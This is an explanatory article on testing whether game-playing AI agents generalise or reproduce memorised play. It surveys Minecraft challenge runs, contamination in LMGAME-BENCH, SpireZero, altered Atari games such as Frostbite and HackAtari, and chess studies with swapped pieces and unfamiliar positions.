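# Testing whether AI agents generalise by changing the objective of familiar games

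## What the test is and why an ordinary game score is not enough

Researchers have tested artificial intelligence on games since the chess and checkers programs of the 1950s, and they usually report a score or a share of games won. These results show how well an agent played, but not why. The agent may understand the game, or it may be repeating play it learned in training. One way to tell these apart is to keep the game but change what counts as success, so that the usual way of winning no longer works. An agent that understands the game should then find another way to win, while one that repeats old play should carry on as before and do badly.

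Human players set themselves tests of this sort for fun. In October 2019 a player known as Hedgey reached the end of Minecraft without mining a block, as Horti reported in *Watch this Minecraft player beat the game without mining a single block*. Players start Minecraft empty-handed in a world made of blocks, and the story ends when they kill the Ender Dragon. They normally begin by mining wood for a pickaxe, then stone, then iron ore and diamonds. Hedgey instead got wood by using creepers, monsters that explode, to blow up trees. Hedgey looted food and armour from villages, shipwrecks and desert pyramids, where TNT blasted through the floors to reach the chests. Hedgey then used buckets of water and lava to make obsidian for a portal to the Nether, the game's underworld. The world, monsters, crafting recipes and dragon were the same as in the ordinary game, but the ban on mining changed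 most of the early plan.

A *challenge run* is the players' term for a playthrough with extra restrictions they choose themselves. Hedgey's was a *forbidden-action run*, an attempt to win without ever using a named action, item or tactic. There are many other kinds, and the dungeon game NetHack tracks such restrictions under the name "conducts". The *standard game* is the game with its usual rules and goal, and an *altered objective* is a changed definition of success in an otherwise identical game.

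### How an agent plays

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, takes in text and often images, and produces text. It cannot press a button, so it needs a *harness*, which is software that shows the model the game, passes on its actions and keeps its notes. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes a fairly simple harness. Four agents, all running Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, each controlled a player in the same world. An agent wrote a short program, for instance to walk to a spot and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks, and an open-source library for Minecraft bots carried it out. The agent then received text giving the player's position, health and belongings, or an error message, and used it to write the next program. It also saved lessons and coordinates in a memory that all four agents shared, because the record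 of a long game becomes too long for a model to take in at once and the agent has to condense it.

The team played the standard game on the Easy setting, with instructions that allowed any means within the rules of survival mode. It had iron tools and diamonds within two hours, and it killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths.

The harness can matter as much as the model. *LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) is a benchmark of six video games whose harness researchers can switch on or off. The share of runs that beat random play was 60% without the harness and 86.7% with it. *Lmgame Bench*, a set of slides on the same benchmark by Hu, Huo and colleagues, gives an example of what goes wrong between model and game: in Super Mario Bros., a model could see a pipe ahead, plan to jump over it, and still get the length of the jump wrong. The strongest models of late 2026 still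 depend on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, scored on how efficiently the agent acts compared with humans. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 54.82 out of 100 on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. At the same effort setting, it scored 99.95 with a harness that handles its reasoning and conversation history differently. A comparison between a standard and an altered game therefore needs the same harness for both.

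*What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces SpireZero, an agent that learned the card game Slay the Spire 2 by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial, error and reward. It contains no language model and was not trained on human games. It receives a reward for how far it got and whether it won, and training shifts its network slightly towards the choices that turned out well. After billions of decisions, SpireZero wins 73% of games at the highest difficulty. On an older version of the game, the same networks win 60%, against 35% for the strongest language-model agent.

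No walkthrough can have helped SpireZero. On the other hand, nobody can ask it to win without a certain card; a new goal reaches it only as a new reward and more training. Agents of this type also tend to fit the exact game they practised on. NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, an account of a paper by the game researcher Julian Togelius and colleagues, notes that a shift of colours or positions on the screen can be enough to make one useless. (The same account describes language models as surprisingly poor at unfamiliar games, which the ARC-AGI-3 scores have since overtaken.)

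### What a high score can hide

Popular games generate a lot of text, such as walkthroughs, strategy guides, fan transcripts and source code. Much of it is on the public web, where developers collect training data for language models. *Contamination* is the presence of a test's content or solutions in a model's training data, and it is probably normal for famous games. It makes even an impressive win hard to interpret. Faldor and colleagues' four agents once jumped into the void on purpose, all within six minutes, to reset a dragon that had got stuck. Players who die wake up at home, and the dragon resets once the arena is empty. Human players also use death as a shortcut home. The agents may have worked out the trick from the rules or remembered it from a forum, and the game log would look the same either way.

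*LMGAME-BENCH* provides the most direct measurement of the problem in games. It uses Ace Attorney, a courtroom drama in which the player is a defence lawyer who exposes false testimony by presenting the right evidence. Fans have put transcripts online. The researchers asked 11 models to write out the evidence lists and cross-examinations of the first two cases, then used Sentence-BERT, a program that scores similarity of meaning, to compare each attempt with the real script. The two real scripts score 0.599 against each other, which is a rough baseline for similarity due to genre alone. The attempts by OpenAI's o3 scored 0.863 and 0.904 against the real scripts. Across the 11 models, those that reproduced more of the script also scored higher in the game, with a correlation of 0.773 (p = 0.005), where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none.

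The correlation does not prove that recall produced the scores. A stronger model may both remember more and reason better, and the individual results are uneven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came third for similarity but scored only 6 in the game, while o1, just behind it in similarity, had the highest game score, 26.

The researchers therefore changed the text. They replaced the names of characters and items with neutral labels, paraphrased the background and the key contradictions, told the models to forget what they knew of the game, and required a cause, a piece of evidence and an effect for every action. Across the six models tested before and after these changes, the correlation between similarity and game score fell from 0.870 (p = 0.024) to 0.617 (p = 0.192). Six models are too few to support the conclusion in *LMGAME-BENCH* that the correlation disappeared. With a sample that small, a correlation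 has to be very high to be significant, and the usual 95% intervals, about 0.2 to 0.99 before the changes and −0.4 to 0.95 after, overlap over most of their length. The researchers also found that the new ranking followed the quality of the models' reasoning, but o3, one of the six models, judged that quality. Recall and score were correlated in a game made almost entirely of text, and the correlation probably weakened once the text changed.

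The evidence is thinner elsewhere in the benchmark. When the researchers shuffled ten frames from the first level of Super Mario Bros. and asked models to put them back in order, the best model had a pairwise accuracy of about 30%, and models' accuracy was not significantly related to their rank in the benchmark. The researchers did not run a check for Tetris, 2048, Candy Crush or the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, arguing that these games have far too many positions for overlap with training data to matter.

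That argument holds for positions but not for plans. In 2048, a puzzle about merging numbered tiles, the standard advice is to keep the largest tile in a corner. This advice fits in one sentence and applies to positions nobody has ever seen, and one of the benchmark's own prompts includes it. *Memorised play* must therefore include plans as well as moves. It means whatever an agent reproduces from training because it fitted the standard game, whether or not it fits the present one. *Generalisation* means using knowledge of how a game works to act well under conditions not met in training.

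### Four ways to change a game

Banning an action or item, as in Hedgey's run, forces a new strategy only if the usual way of winning depends on that action or item. For example, a ban on mining in Minecraft would rule out the standard opening, but most players would hardly notice a ban on fishing.

Changing a game's win condition gives the player a new goal but leaves every action available. Someone might ask a player of the Atari game Frostbite to finish with the lowest possible score, which makes normally good moves bad. But a new goal can require almost no change in strategy. If the task were to kill the Ender Dragon in Minecraft while wearing a helmet, the player could put on a helmet and follow the usual plan.

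Unlike bans and new win conditions, which alter only the objective, a rule change alters the game itself, and Wang and colleagues' work shows how unpredictable the consequences are. After one update to Slay the Spire 2 changed 57 cards, 69 relics and 35 monsters, the win rate of SpireZero's version for one character, the Ironclad, fell by ten percentage points. The researchers reversed the changes one at a time and found that a single card, Forgotten Ritual, accounted for nearly all of the loss. The card used to supply energy for playing other cards whenever the player used it, but after the update it did so only if the player had removed another card from the fight in the same turn. The other 77 changes they examined for this character together had little effect.

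The last possibility is to change only the game's appearance. SpireBench, which according to *AlphaDefect* (2026) tested 20 language models on the whole of the original Slay the Spire, includes a version with a new name for every term in the game. Luo and colleagues report that this renaming showed that part of the models' performance came from prior knowledge of the game. Similarly, *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguises tic-tac-toe as a game about numbers in a magic square. The moves that won before still win, so the agent does not need a new strategy. If the score drops, the agent was relying partly on familiar names or a familiar layout. If the score holds, the agent may have reasoned afresh, or it may have recognised the game and reused the old strategy. For that reason, the tic-tac-toe study also counted how often the summaries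 of a model's reasoning named the hidden game.

Whether a changed objective forces new play depends on how far the standard game's best strategy falls short of the best available play under the new objective. If the gap is close to zero, an agent can pass the test with memorised play.

Luo and colleagues sort such tests by what the designers hold back from training. A new map or level changes the layout but keeps the rules. A new mode changes the objectives, opponents, difficulty or rules within the same game, and a new game may change everything. They warn against treating these categories as steps of difficulty, because a new mode can disrupt an agent more than a new game with familiar controls. Changing the objective counts as a new mode, so success supports only the fairly narrow claim that the agent adapts to particular variants of that game. Because the game's appearance and controls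 stay the same, a failure is more likely to come from the agent's choice of what to do than from how it perceives the game or carries out actions.

It also matters whether anyone tells the agent about the change. Hedgey knew the restriction from the start, and a language-model agent can read one in its instructions. With an *unannounced change*, the agent has to work out what changed from what happens, so the test measures whether it notices the change as well as how it replans. The researchers had a list of the changes in each game update, but SpireZero had only its results to learn from. After a few hours of further training it had recovered its win rate, mostly by giving up the card Forgotten Ritual. The researchers then restored the card's original rule. The agent was offered the card 156 times and never took it, so it could not find out that the card worked again. Even with further training,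 its preference for the card took 400 to 500 million decisions to return to about half its former level.

### From a lower score to a conclusion

If an agent does well on the standard game and badly on the altered one, this can be taken as evidence that its standard score rested on memorised play. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) describes the general form of this reasoning, in which performance on tasks from the training data counts as a sign of memorisation and performance on tasks unlike them as a sign of generalisation. For altered games, the inference is valid only if four other explanations for the difference in scores can be ruled out.

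An agent may score lower on the altered game because the game is harder. Hedgey is a capable player but still needed luck. A cave system happened to lead straight to the portal that opens the way to the dragon, and without it the only option was to blast downwards with TNT and hope to reach the portal. Any agent's score would fall under that restriction, even if the agent understood Minecraft perfectly. A drop in score is therefore informative only when the agent's score is compared with that of a *reference player*, which is a human, search program or trained bot that has adapted to the new conditions.

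The agent may instead have misunderstood the instruction. In Hedgey's run, explosions broke many blocks. An agent that took "no mining" to mean that no block may ever break would rule out the trees and the pyramid floors, and would then fail a stricter task than its testers intended.

An agent may also ignore the ban. This is the hardest of the four to separate from memorised play, because a strong habit is only one possible reason an agent might mine. An instruction given once at the start of a 27-hour game may be lost when the agent condenses its record, or the agent may give the goal more weight than the restriction. A score of zero for breaking the rule does not show whether the agent could have won while following it.

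Scores from only a few games can also mislead by chance. An agent that wins half its games in the long run will win three or fewer out of ten about one time in six, which on a small test looks just like a collapse in performance. Wang and colleagues measured most of SpireZero's win rates over 2,000 games, but Faldor and colleagues' Minecraft result comes from a single run. So do some of the entries in *LMGAME-BENCH*, where cost limited o1 and o3 to one attempt per game in most cases.

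Even with all four ruled out, "memorised" can be too simple a description of the failure. SpireZero had learned the new rule for the changed Forgotten Ritual card but did not plan around it. When it held the ritual during a fight, along with a partner card that could meet the new condition, it seldom wasted the ritual by playing it first. If the researchers made the enabling move for it, SpireZero often played the ritual next, but it rarely made that move itself.

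A good score on the altered game may also reflect contamination, because challenge runs have their own guides, videos and press coverage. Horti's article, for example, has been online since 2019 and describes the no-mining route through Minecraft almost step by step.

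## Atari: new goals for Frostbite and easier versions of familiar games

Frostbite is a 1983 game for the Atari 2600 console. The player controls Frostbite Bailey, who has to build an igloo and get inside before the temperature falls from 45 degrees to zero. Four rows of ice floes drift left and right across the water. Landing on a white floe adds a block to the igloo and, as Old School Gamer Magazine notes, turns the whole row blue. Blue rows add nothing, but once all four are blue they turn white again. The igloo takes 15 blocks, and Bailey can drown, freeze or run into geese, crabs and bears while building it. In *JAXtari*, a set of rebuilt Atari games, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) list the scoring as 10 points times the level number for each white floe and 200 points for each fish Bailey catches.

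*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) used Frostbite to compare people with the Deep Q-Network (DQN), DeepMind's 2015 reinforcement-learning program. DQN learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen and the score, starting afresh for each game. It reached human level or better on 29 of them, but not on Frostbite.

DQN trained on 200 million frames of Frostbite, about 924 hours of play, and reused each frame about eight more times during training. The professional player in DeepMind's comparison practised for about two hours, yet DQN scored less than 10% as much. Later versions reached 83% and 96% of the player's score, but they also learned slowly. The version that reached 83% was at 46% after 231 hours and below 3.5% after two hours, compared with about 1.5% for random play.

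Two of the paper's authors, Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then scored 7,810 and 6,710 within 15 to 20 minutes of practice. The professional averaged 4,335. These were single sessions by two people, so they show that a beginner can become competent in minutes, but not how often that happens.

A reviewer objected that people and DQN were not doing the same task, since people bring years of experience of games and the world, while DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said this was their point. Comparing DQN's 924 hours of play with people's two is therefore a poor way to compare learning methods, because the two hours leave out what the players already knew. The objection matters less for their argument about goals, because by the end of training DQN had seen far more Frostbite than any of the people had.

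### Eleven new goals

Lake and colleagues asked readers to imagine playing Frostbite with any of eleven new goals. They argued that people could take these on with little or no retraining, while DQN's performance would collapse without retraining. They did not test people or a network on any of these goals.

DQN's performance can be expected to collapse when the goal changes because it learns the value of actions for one particular goal. For a screen *s* and a joystick action *a*, it estimates *Q(s, a)*, the total future reward from taking that action now and playing as well as possible afterwards, and picks the action with the highest value. Suppose Bailey is standing next to a white floe on level 1. The value of jumping combines facts about the game (he will land, and the igloo will gain a block) and facts about the goal (landing earns 10 points) in one number. If the goal changes, that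 number is wrong, and DQN can't calculate a new one because it doesn't separately predict what will happen in the game. This is *model-free* learning. A *model-based* agent predicts what each action leads to, so it can search for actions that serve whatever goal it has.

As with SpireZero, nobody can simply tell DQN about a new goal. It would therefore fail on most of the eleven goals because of its design, and an experiment would mainly confirm this.

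The goals differ a great deal in how much they would demand of a good Frostbite player:

| Goal | Does ordinary high-scoring play already serve it? |
|---|---|
| Reach the furthest level, whatever the score | Almost entirely, since later levels also pay more per floe |
| Last as long as possible without dying | Mostly, since Bailey freezes unless he finishes each igloo |
| Catch as many fish as possible | Partly, since fish pay well, but a fish collector would stay out longer |
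| Discover secret Easter eggs | Partly, since at least one appears only at a high score |
| Get as close as possible to 100, 300, 1,000 or 3,000 points without going over | Only until the player gets near the target and has to stop scoring |
| Beat a friend, but only just | Only until the player is slightly ahead |
| Finish each level at the last possible moment | Only until the igloo is ready, when the player has to wait |
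| Touch every floe on the screen exactly once | No, since ordinary play keeps returning to the same rows and has no reason to visit every floe |
| Get the lowest possible score | No, this reverses the usual goal |
| Die as quickly as possible | No, this also rewards what the player normally avoids |
| Teach a friend to play as efficiently as possible | Only in part, and the result depends on the friend |

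The Easter egg is a "Magic Fish". According to Everygamegoing, a site about old games, it appears near the score once the player has enough points, so an agent that tried only to score points could find it by accident.

The usual strategy falls furthest short on the two reversed goals, so they have the highest *cost of the old strategy*. But they are weak tests because a bad player can easily achieve them. Bailey scores zero if he stands on the shore until he freezes, so an agent that had stopped working would do very well at getting the lowest score. Random play would also do well, as it averages only 66 points. The exact-score and every-floe goals are better in this respect because neither the usual strategy nor random play is likely to achieve them. A short program could check most of the goals from the state of the game, but it could not check whether a friend has learned to play.

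### Should the model be built in or learned?

DeepMind researchers, including several of DQN's creators, replied in *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). They agreed that humanlike intelligence needs rich internal models and did not dispute the claim about new goals, but they disagreed about where the models should come from. Lake and colleagues were open to engineers building knowledge in by hand. The DeepMind group thought this would not scale, because someone playing Frostbite, for example, may draw on knowledge of igloos, ice floes, cold water, polar bears, lives and points, and nobody can write all of that down for every subject. The group also pointed out that a hand-built model relies on its designer's own long experience, so it still depends on prior learning.

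They proposed instead that agents learn both the model and how to use it. They argued that a model is valuable because it supports useful behaviour, and that training should fit it to the range of tasks the agent is likely to meet. This is a reason to expect an agent trained on only one goal to struggle with others, since its training doesn't reward knowledge that only those other goals require. They also expected that model-free methods would come to need much less data, and thought it too early to limit them to a supporting role.

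Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman, two of the four authors of the Frostbite argument, later helped build an agent of the kind they had called for. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, presented EMPA, the Exploring, Modeling, Planning Agent. EMPA starts with a small language for describing games, which covers types of object, what happens when two objects touch, and what ends the game. As it plays, it looks for the description θ that best explains what it has seen, using Bayes' rule:

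p(θ | states, actions) ∝ p(states | θ, actions) × p(θ)

It explores by bringing together objects it has not yet seen touch, and it plans by running its best description forward as a simulator.

The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people and with DDQN, an improved DQN, on 90 simple games. They measured learning efficiency as the share of a game's levels completed, multiplied by the number of levels completed per step of play. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games, while DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67. In one game, the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding monsters. A variant requires three keys. People and EMPA could win every level of the variant within 2,000 steps, but DDQN needed 800,000 to reach the third level and never got past it.

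Some of the 90 games were variants of others with different win or loss conditions, but no participant played more than one variant of the same game. The study compared how fast each player learned a game from the start, so it did not measure what happens when the goal of a familiar game changes. Tsividis and colleagues say that EMPA could be extended to pursue goals such as losing as quickly as possible, because its planner can easily take a new goal. That seems likely for losing quickly, since EMPA already learns what causes a loss, but they did not try it.

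EMPA also illustrates DeepMind's objection. The researchers wrote the games in the same language that EMPA uses to describe them, and gave EMPA a list of objects and positions instead of an image. Its success shows that an agent can learn roughly as fast as people when its built-in assumptions fit the games. The researchers acknowledge that it remains an open question whether EMPA would learn as fast in a world that its language describes badly.

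### Making a familiar game easier

Lake and colleagues also predicted that DQN would fail if the colours or appearance of objects changed. Unlike their claim about goals, this prediction has been tested on a large scale. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) trained agents on ordinary Atari games, then tested them, without further training, on versions that should be no harder for a person.

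Their clearest example is Pong, in which two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The computer's paddle moves down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it, so it is usually at about the same height as the ball. An agent can therefore learn to position its own paddle by watching the opponent instead of the ball, and this will not show in the score as long as the opponent behaves normally. Earlier work by members of the same team had found that agents do learn to play this way. Images of which parts of the screen mattered to the network did not help detect this, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

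To break the link, the researchers found where the console's memory stores the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever the ball was moving towards the agent, they overwrote the opponent's vertical position with its previous value, so the opponent stood still after hitting the ball until the agent returned it. An agent that followed the ball would have no trouble with this, but DQN's score fell from 19 to −15, on a scale where 21 is a perfect win and −21 a total loss.

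The researchers made more than 224 such variations across 33 games and released them as HackAtari. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same procedure, training agents on 13 original games and then testing them on HackAtari variants. Some variations only change colours or shift an object by a few pixels. Others stop the traffic in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, or line up Frostbite's floes and hold them still. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs to rescue her joey, and one variation removes the monkeys and coconuts that can kill her. The variation closest to a forbidden-action run is in the flying game River Raid. It lets the player shoot only when an obstacle is unavoidable, and awards points for dodging enemies.

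The study included six agents that learn from pixels. Four were DQN and its relatives, and the other two, PPO and IMPALA, learn a policy more directly. The study also included agents that receive information about objects, such as SCoBots, which make decisions with a tree of explicit rules. The human players, ordinary people recruited online, practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played one variation for 15. The paper gives the number of participants as 128, 134 and 160 in different places, with at least eight per game.

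The table shows scores on the original game and then on the variation. Agents' scores are averages over the middle half of their games.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | SCoBots | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent pauses | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | 16 → 17 | −15 → −12 |
| Boxing: player turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 51 → 51 | −3 → −1 |
| Freeway: cars stop | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 30 → 41 | 18 → 36 |
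| Frostbite: floes stay still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,931 → 70 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no dangers | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| River Raid: restricted fire | 14,030 → 757 | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 | 2,230 → 2,741 | 2,407 → 13,223 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 293 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |

The Frostbite row bears directly on the 2016 argument. DQN now scored above the professional's average of about 4,335, closing the gap in points, at least under these test conditions. But it lost nearly all of that score when the floes stopped moving.

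To compare games with different scoring, Delfosse and colleagues calculated a performance change:

PC = [(M_new − R_new) − (M_old − R_old)] / |M_old − R_old|

M is the player's score and R is the score of random play on the same version. Random play scored 71 on the original Frostbite and 7.5 on the variation, which gives a change of about −96% for DQN and about +480% for people. IMPALA was the most robust pixel agent, but its performance still fell by more than half on 10 of 15 games. On a scale where 1 is the gap between random play and an expert human, average scores fell by 0.5 for IMPALA, by 1.0 to 1.4 for the other five pixel agents and by 0.2 for SCoBots.

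One exception was a variation of the collecting game Asterix, where IMPALA's score rose from 3,543 to 240,218. Random play also scored over nine times as much as on the original, so the variation probably offered more points. Subtracting the random score does not fully correct for such a change.

### Why an easier version is a strong test

Earlier researchers had tested Atari agents on harder versions of their games, where a lower score may just reflect the added difficulty, as with Hedgey's Minecraft run. Added difficulty can't explain a lower score on an easier version. If an agent can time its jumps across moving floes because it understands what floes do, it should have no trouble with floes that stay still. These agents also receive no instructions, so they can't have misread or ignored any. Drops this large over 30 games are very unlikely to be chance.

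The design depends on the variations being easier than the original games, and the human players' scores test whether they are. People scored higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where a new maze lowered their average from 997 to 674. The researchers suggest that players were tired or had grown used to a safe route through the old maze. They still count all 15 variations as simplifications, although the human scores support this for only 13.

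The human comparison also has a weakness, because people could learn during their 15 minutes with the variation, while the agents' networks were fixed. Part of the human gain may therefore come from practice. It would be fairer to compare the agents with people's first few attempts, or to let the agents keep learning. The comparison is a poor measure of absolute skill too, because people played Pong badly before and after the change and finished only three points ahead of the DQN whose score had just collapsed.

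An agent may score lower on an easier version of a game because it fails to recognise the scene or because it has no suitable plan, and the lower score alone does not show which. The Boxing result is almost certainly a failure of recognition, since only a colour changed. Results from agents that receive objects instead of raw pixels help to separate the two explanations. These agents mostly coped with new colours, but many still failed when the game behaved differently. One of them, a network given a list of objects and their positions, fell from 19 to −20 in Pong. It had the ball's exact position but had evidently learned to rely on something else.

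Kangaroo, River Raid and Seaquest come closest to an altered objective. In Kangaroo, the pixel agents had learned to earn points by punching monkeys and neglected to rescue the joey. The score was their only goal, and they collected far more points than the human players did, so they had not misunderstood the game. When the variation removed this source of points, people climbed to the joey, while the agents scored almost nothing. This is good evidence of memorised play, because another way to score was available and easier than before.

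Much of this, including the need to retrain for every new goal and the 924 hours of practice, applies only to agents trained on a single game in a single form. If an agent has never seen its boxer in red, nothing in its training has taught it that colour is irrelevant. Training on many colours, layouts or goals could change these results. A language model would start Frostbite with knowledge from far outside the game, and the Atari results cannot show how well such an agent would play. The case for easier variants still holds, because it does not depend on how the agent learned to play.

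### Changing the reward

JAXtari, the newer set of Atari games, lets researchers change the scoring directly. One option in the space shooter Asteroids penalises the player for shooting, and one in Bank Heist sets the reward for blowing up a police car to −500. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on 15 original JAXtari games and found that the agents performed worse under most modifications, including those that simplified the game.

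However, a reward change must be interpreted differently from a colour change, because the pixel-based agents don't see the reward. If shooting starts to lose points, an agent that cannot learn will keep shooting however well it understands Asteroids. The JAXtari researchers warn that some modifications change the objective or the best policy, which makes comparisons ambiguous, and they recommend keeping reward changes separate from visual ones. Their software can run 100 million steps of training in under an hour on one graphics processor, so researchers could run a better test by training a new agent under the altered reward and using it as the reference player.

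Agents that plan as they go can respond to a new reward immediately. Pérez-Liébana, Samothrakis and colleagues tested six such agents in *Analyzing the Robustness of General Video Game Playing Agents*. All six came from the General Video Game AI competition, and four had won rounds of it in 2014 and 2015. Each agent has 40 milliseconds per move, during which it can try out actions in a simulator called a *forward model*. The researchers ran each agent 500 times on each of four games. They ranked the agents as the competition does, by wins, then score, then speed, with points for each place as in Formula 1.

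They then changed the conditions in five ways. In one setting, every action reduced the score by one point. In another, the forward model shrank rewards by 10% for each step into the future. The other three settings replaced an action with a random one a quarter of the time, in both the game and the forward model, in the game only, or in the model only. The table gives each agent's rank and its share of games won.

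| Agent | Original | Action cost | Discounted reward | Noise in both | Noise in game | Noise in model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLETS | 1 (89%) | 2 (89%) | 1 (81%) | 6 (50%) | 4 (40%) | 2 (64%) |
| YBCRIBER | 2 (89%) | 1 (95%) | 6 (56%) | 3 (49%) | 2 (47%) | 3 (77%) |
| Return42 | 3 (82%) | 5 (71%) | 5 (56%) | 2 (51%) | 5 (34%) | 6 (38%) |
| YOLOBOT | 4 (73%) | 3 (73%) | 4 (64%) | 5 (54%) | 3 (50%) | 4 (64%) |
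| OLMCTS | 4 (82%) | 4 (83%) | 2 (87%) | 1 (75%) | 1 (69%) | 1 (83%) |
| RHGA | 5 (78%) | 6 (80%) | 3 (81%) | 4 (54%) | 6 (42%) | 5 (57%) |

OLMCTS, one of two sample agents that came with the competition software, judged positions only by the score and whether the game was won or lost. It originally tied for fourth place but came first in all three noisy settings. The more elaborate prize-winners had probably relied on the simulator being accurate. OLETS, which originally ranked first, came last when both the game and the model were noisy.

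The two reward settings changed what the agents planned for, but the ranking still put wins first, so neither setting fully changed the objective. The agents also mostly won these four games, so they might rank differently on harder ones. Even so, the results complicate the use of altered rewards to detect memorised play, since a planner can do badly under a new reward simply because its search method does not suit it. These agents choose moves by simulation and have no trained network that could have memorised how to play, yet YBCRIBER won 95% of its games when each action deducted a point and only 56% when future rewards were discounted.

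## Chess with changed rules and unfamiliar positions

Chess suits tests of language models because their training data includes a lot of writing about it and testers can measure mistakes. The Lichess Masters database alone holds more than 2.7 million games by strong players, and books and forums cover the common openings at length. The rules are exact, so a short program can check whether a move is legal. Chess has about 10^43 legal positions, so almost none of them have ever occurred in a game. Chess programs, or *engines*, play far better than any human and can grade moves even in these new positions.

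The usual grade is *centipawn loss*. An engine expresses how well a player stands in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* defines the loss from a move as

loss = min(max(0, E_before − E_after), 1,000)

where E is the engine's evaluation from the point of view of the player who moved. If a player stands half a pawn ahead before a move and one and a half pawns behind after it, the move loses 200 centipawns. The best move loses nothing. A loss below 10 is about as good as the engine's choice, and a loss far above 100 is a blunder. The cap of 1,000 keeps a single disaster from dominating an average. Engines are not perfect, since nobody has solved chess, but their errors are tiny compared with those of most language models.

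### Swapping the knights and bishops

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested four language models on familiar tasks and on versions with one condition changed, such as addition in base 9 instead of base 10. In the chess task, the models judged whether every move in a four-move opening was legal. In the changed version, the knights and bishops swapped starting squares. The pieces still moved as usual, so a model that could track them around the board should have done about equally well on both versions.

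The researchers generated 400 openings. Half were legal only from the normal starting position and half only from the swapped one, so guessing would give 50%. GPT-4, prompted to think step by step, scored 87.8% on the normal version and 53.6% on the swapped one, which is too close to 50% to rule out guessing with 400 openings. Without that prompt, it scored 73.8% and 50.0%. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model fell from about 60% to about 50%. PaLM 2 scored near 50% even on the normal version, so the swap could hardly lower its score.

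A model could also score low because it missed the instruction about the swap. Wu and colleagues therefore asked each model where the knights and bishops started, 15 times for each of the eight pieces. GPT-4 was right every time, but PaLM 2 was right only 23.3% of the time under the swapped setup, so its legality score is weak evidence about its reasoning.

GPT-4 did not just keep using the normal setup either. Every opening was legal in exactly one version, so the swap reversed the correct answers. A model that ignored the swap but was otherwise as accurate as before would have scored about 12%. GPT-4 may have used the new setup some of the time, or lost track of the pieces as they moved. Naming the starting squares is much easier than following several moves, so the check cannot show which of these happened.

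The same study changed a rule in the card game SET, where three cards form a set if each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. Under the changed rule, exactly two of the cards had to have the same number of symbols. GPT-4's accuracy at finding the missing third card fell from 100% to 61%, although it scored 96% on the comprehension check. But the changed task is also a little harder, because two cards normally determine the third completely, while under the new rule they leave two possible numbers. The chess swap is the better test because it has no obvious imbalance of this kind.

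Wu and colleagues did not test people, but they expected that people might also do worse under time pressure, though not with plenty of time to think. They also found that models that scored higher on the normal tasks usually scored higher on the changed ones, and concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model. The results are now mainly of historical interest because the models tested predate *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

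### Normal rules, unfamiliar positions

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* keeps the rules of chess but varies how familiar the positions are. The study dates from January 2026, and a later version added newer models. It uses 500 positions of each of three kinds. Familiar positions are openings that occur at least 1,000 times in the Lichess Masters database. Nearby positions come from ten random legal moves by each side and do not appear in the database. For unfamiliar positions, a program placed both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares and kept the result if it was legal and not in the database.

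The researchers cannot see what the models trained on, so they use the database as a stand-in for the training data. To find out when games reach positions outside the database, they simulated 50 games of strong play and looked up every position. Most early positions were in the database, but the share dropped quickly as the games went on.

Each model received the position as a line of text and had to name the best move, without a list of legal moves. The chess engine Stockfish graded the answers, counting an illegal move as a loss of 1,000 centipawns, the same as being checkmated. The table shows the average centipawn loss, with the share of illegal moves in brackets. The GPT rows use the researchers' second scoring of the same answers, which gave similar results to the main scoring.

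| Model | Familiar | Nearby | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 648 (63%) | 893 (82%) | 989 (96%) |
| GPT-4o | 175 (14%) | 514 (28%) | 849 (68%) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 56 (3%) | 441 (21%) | 838 (65%) |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9 (0%) | 70 (0%) | 287 (12%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 14 (0.2%) | 207 (8%) | 729 (52%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning off | 35 (2%) | 434 (17%) | 830 (72%) |

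Every model played worse as positions became less familiar. Illegal moves explain only part of the decline. When only legal moves are counted, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 26 centipawns per move in familiar positions, about a quarter as much as a program choosing legal moves at random. In unfamiliar positions, the GPT models did better than random only when they used extended reasoning.

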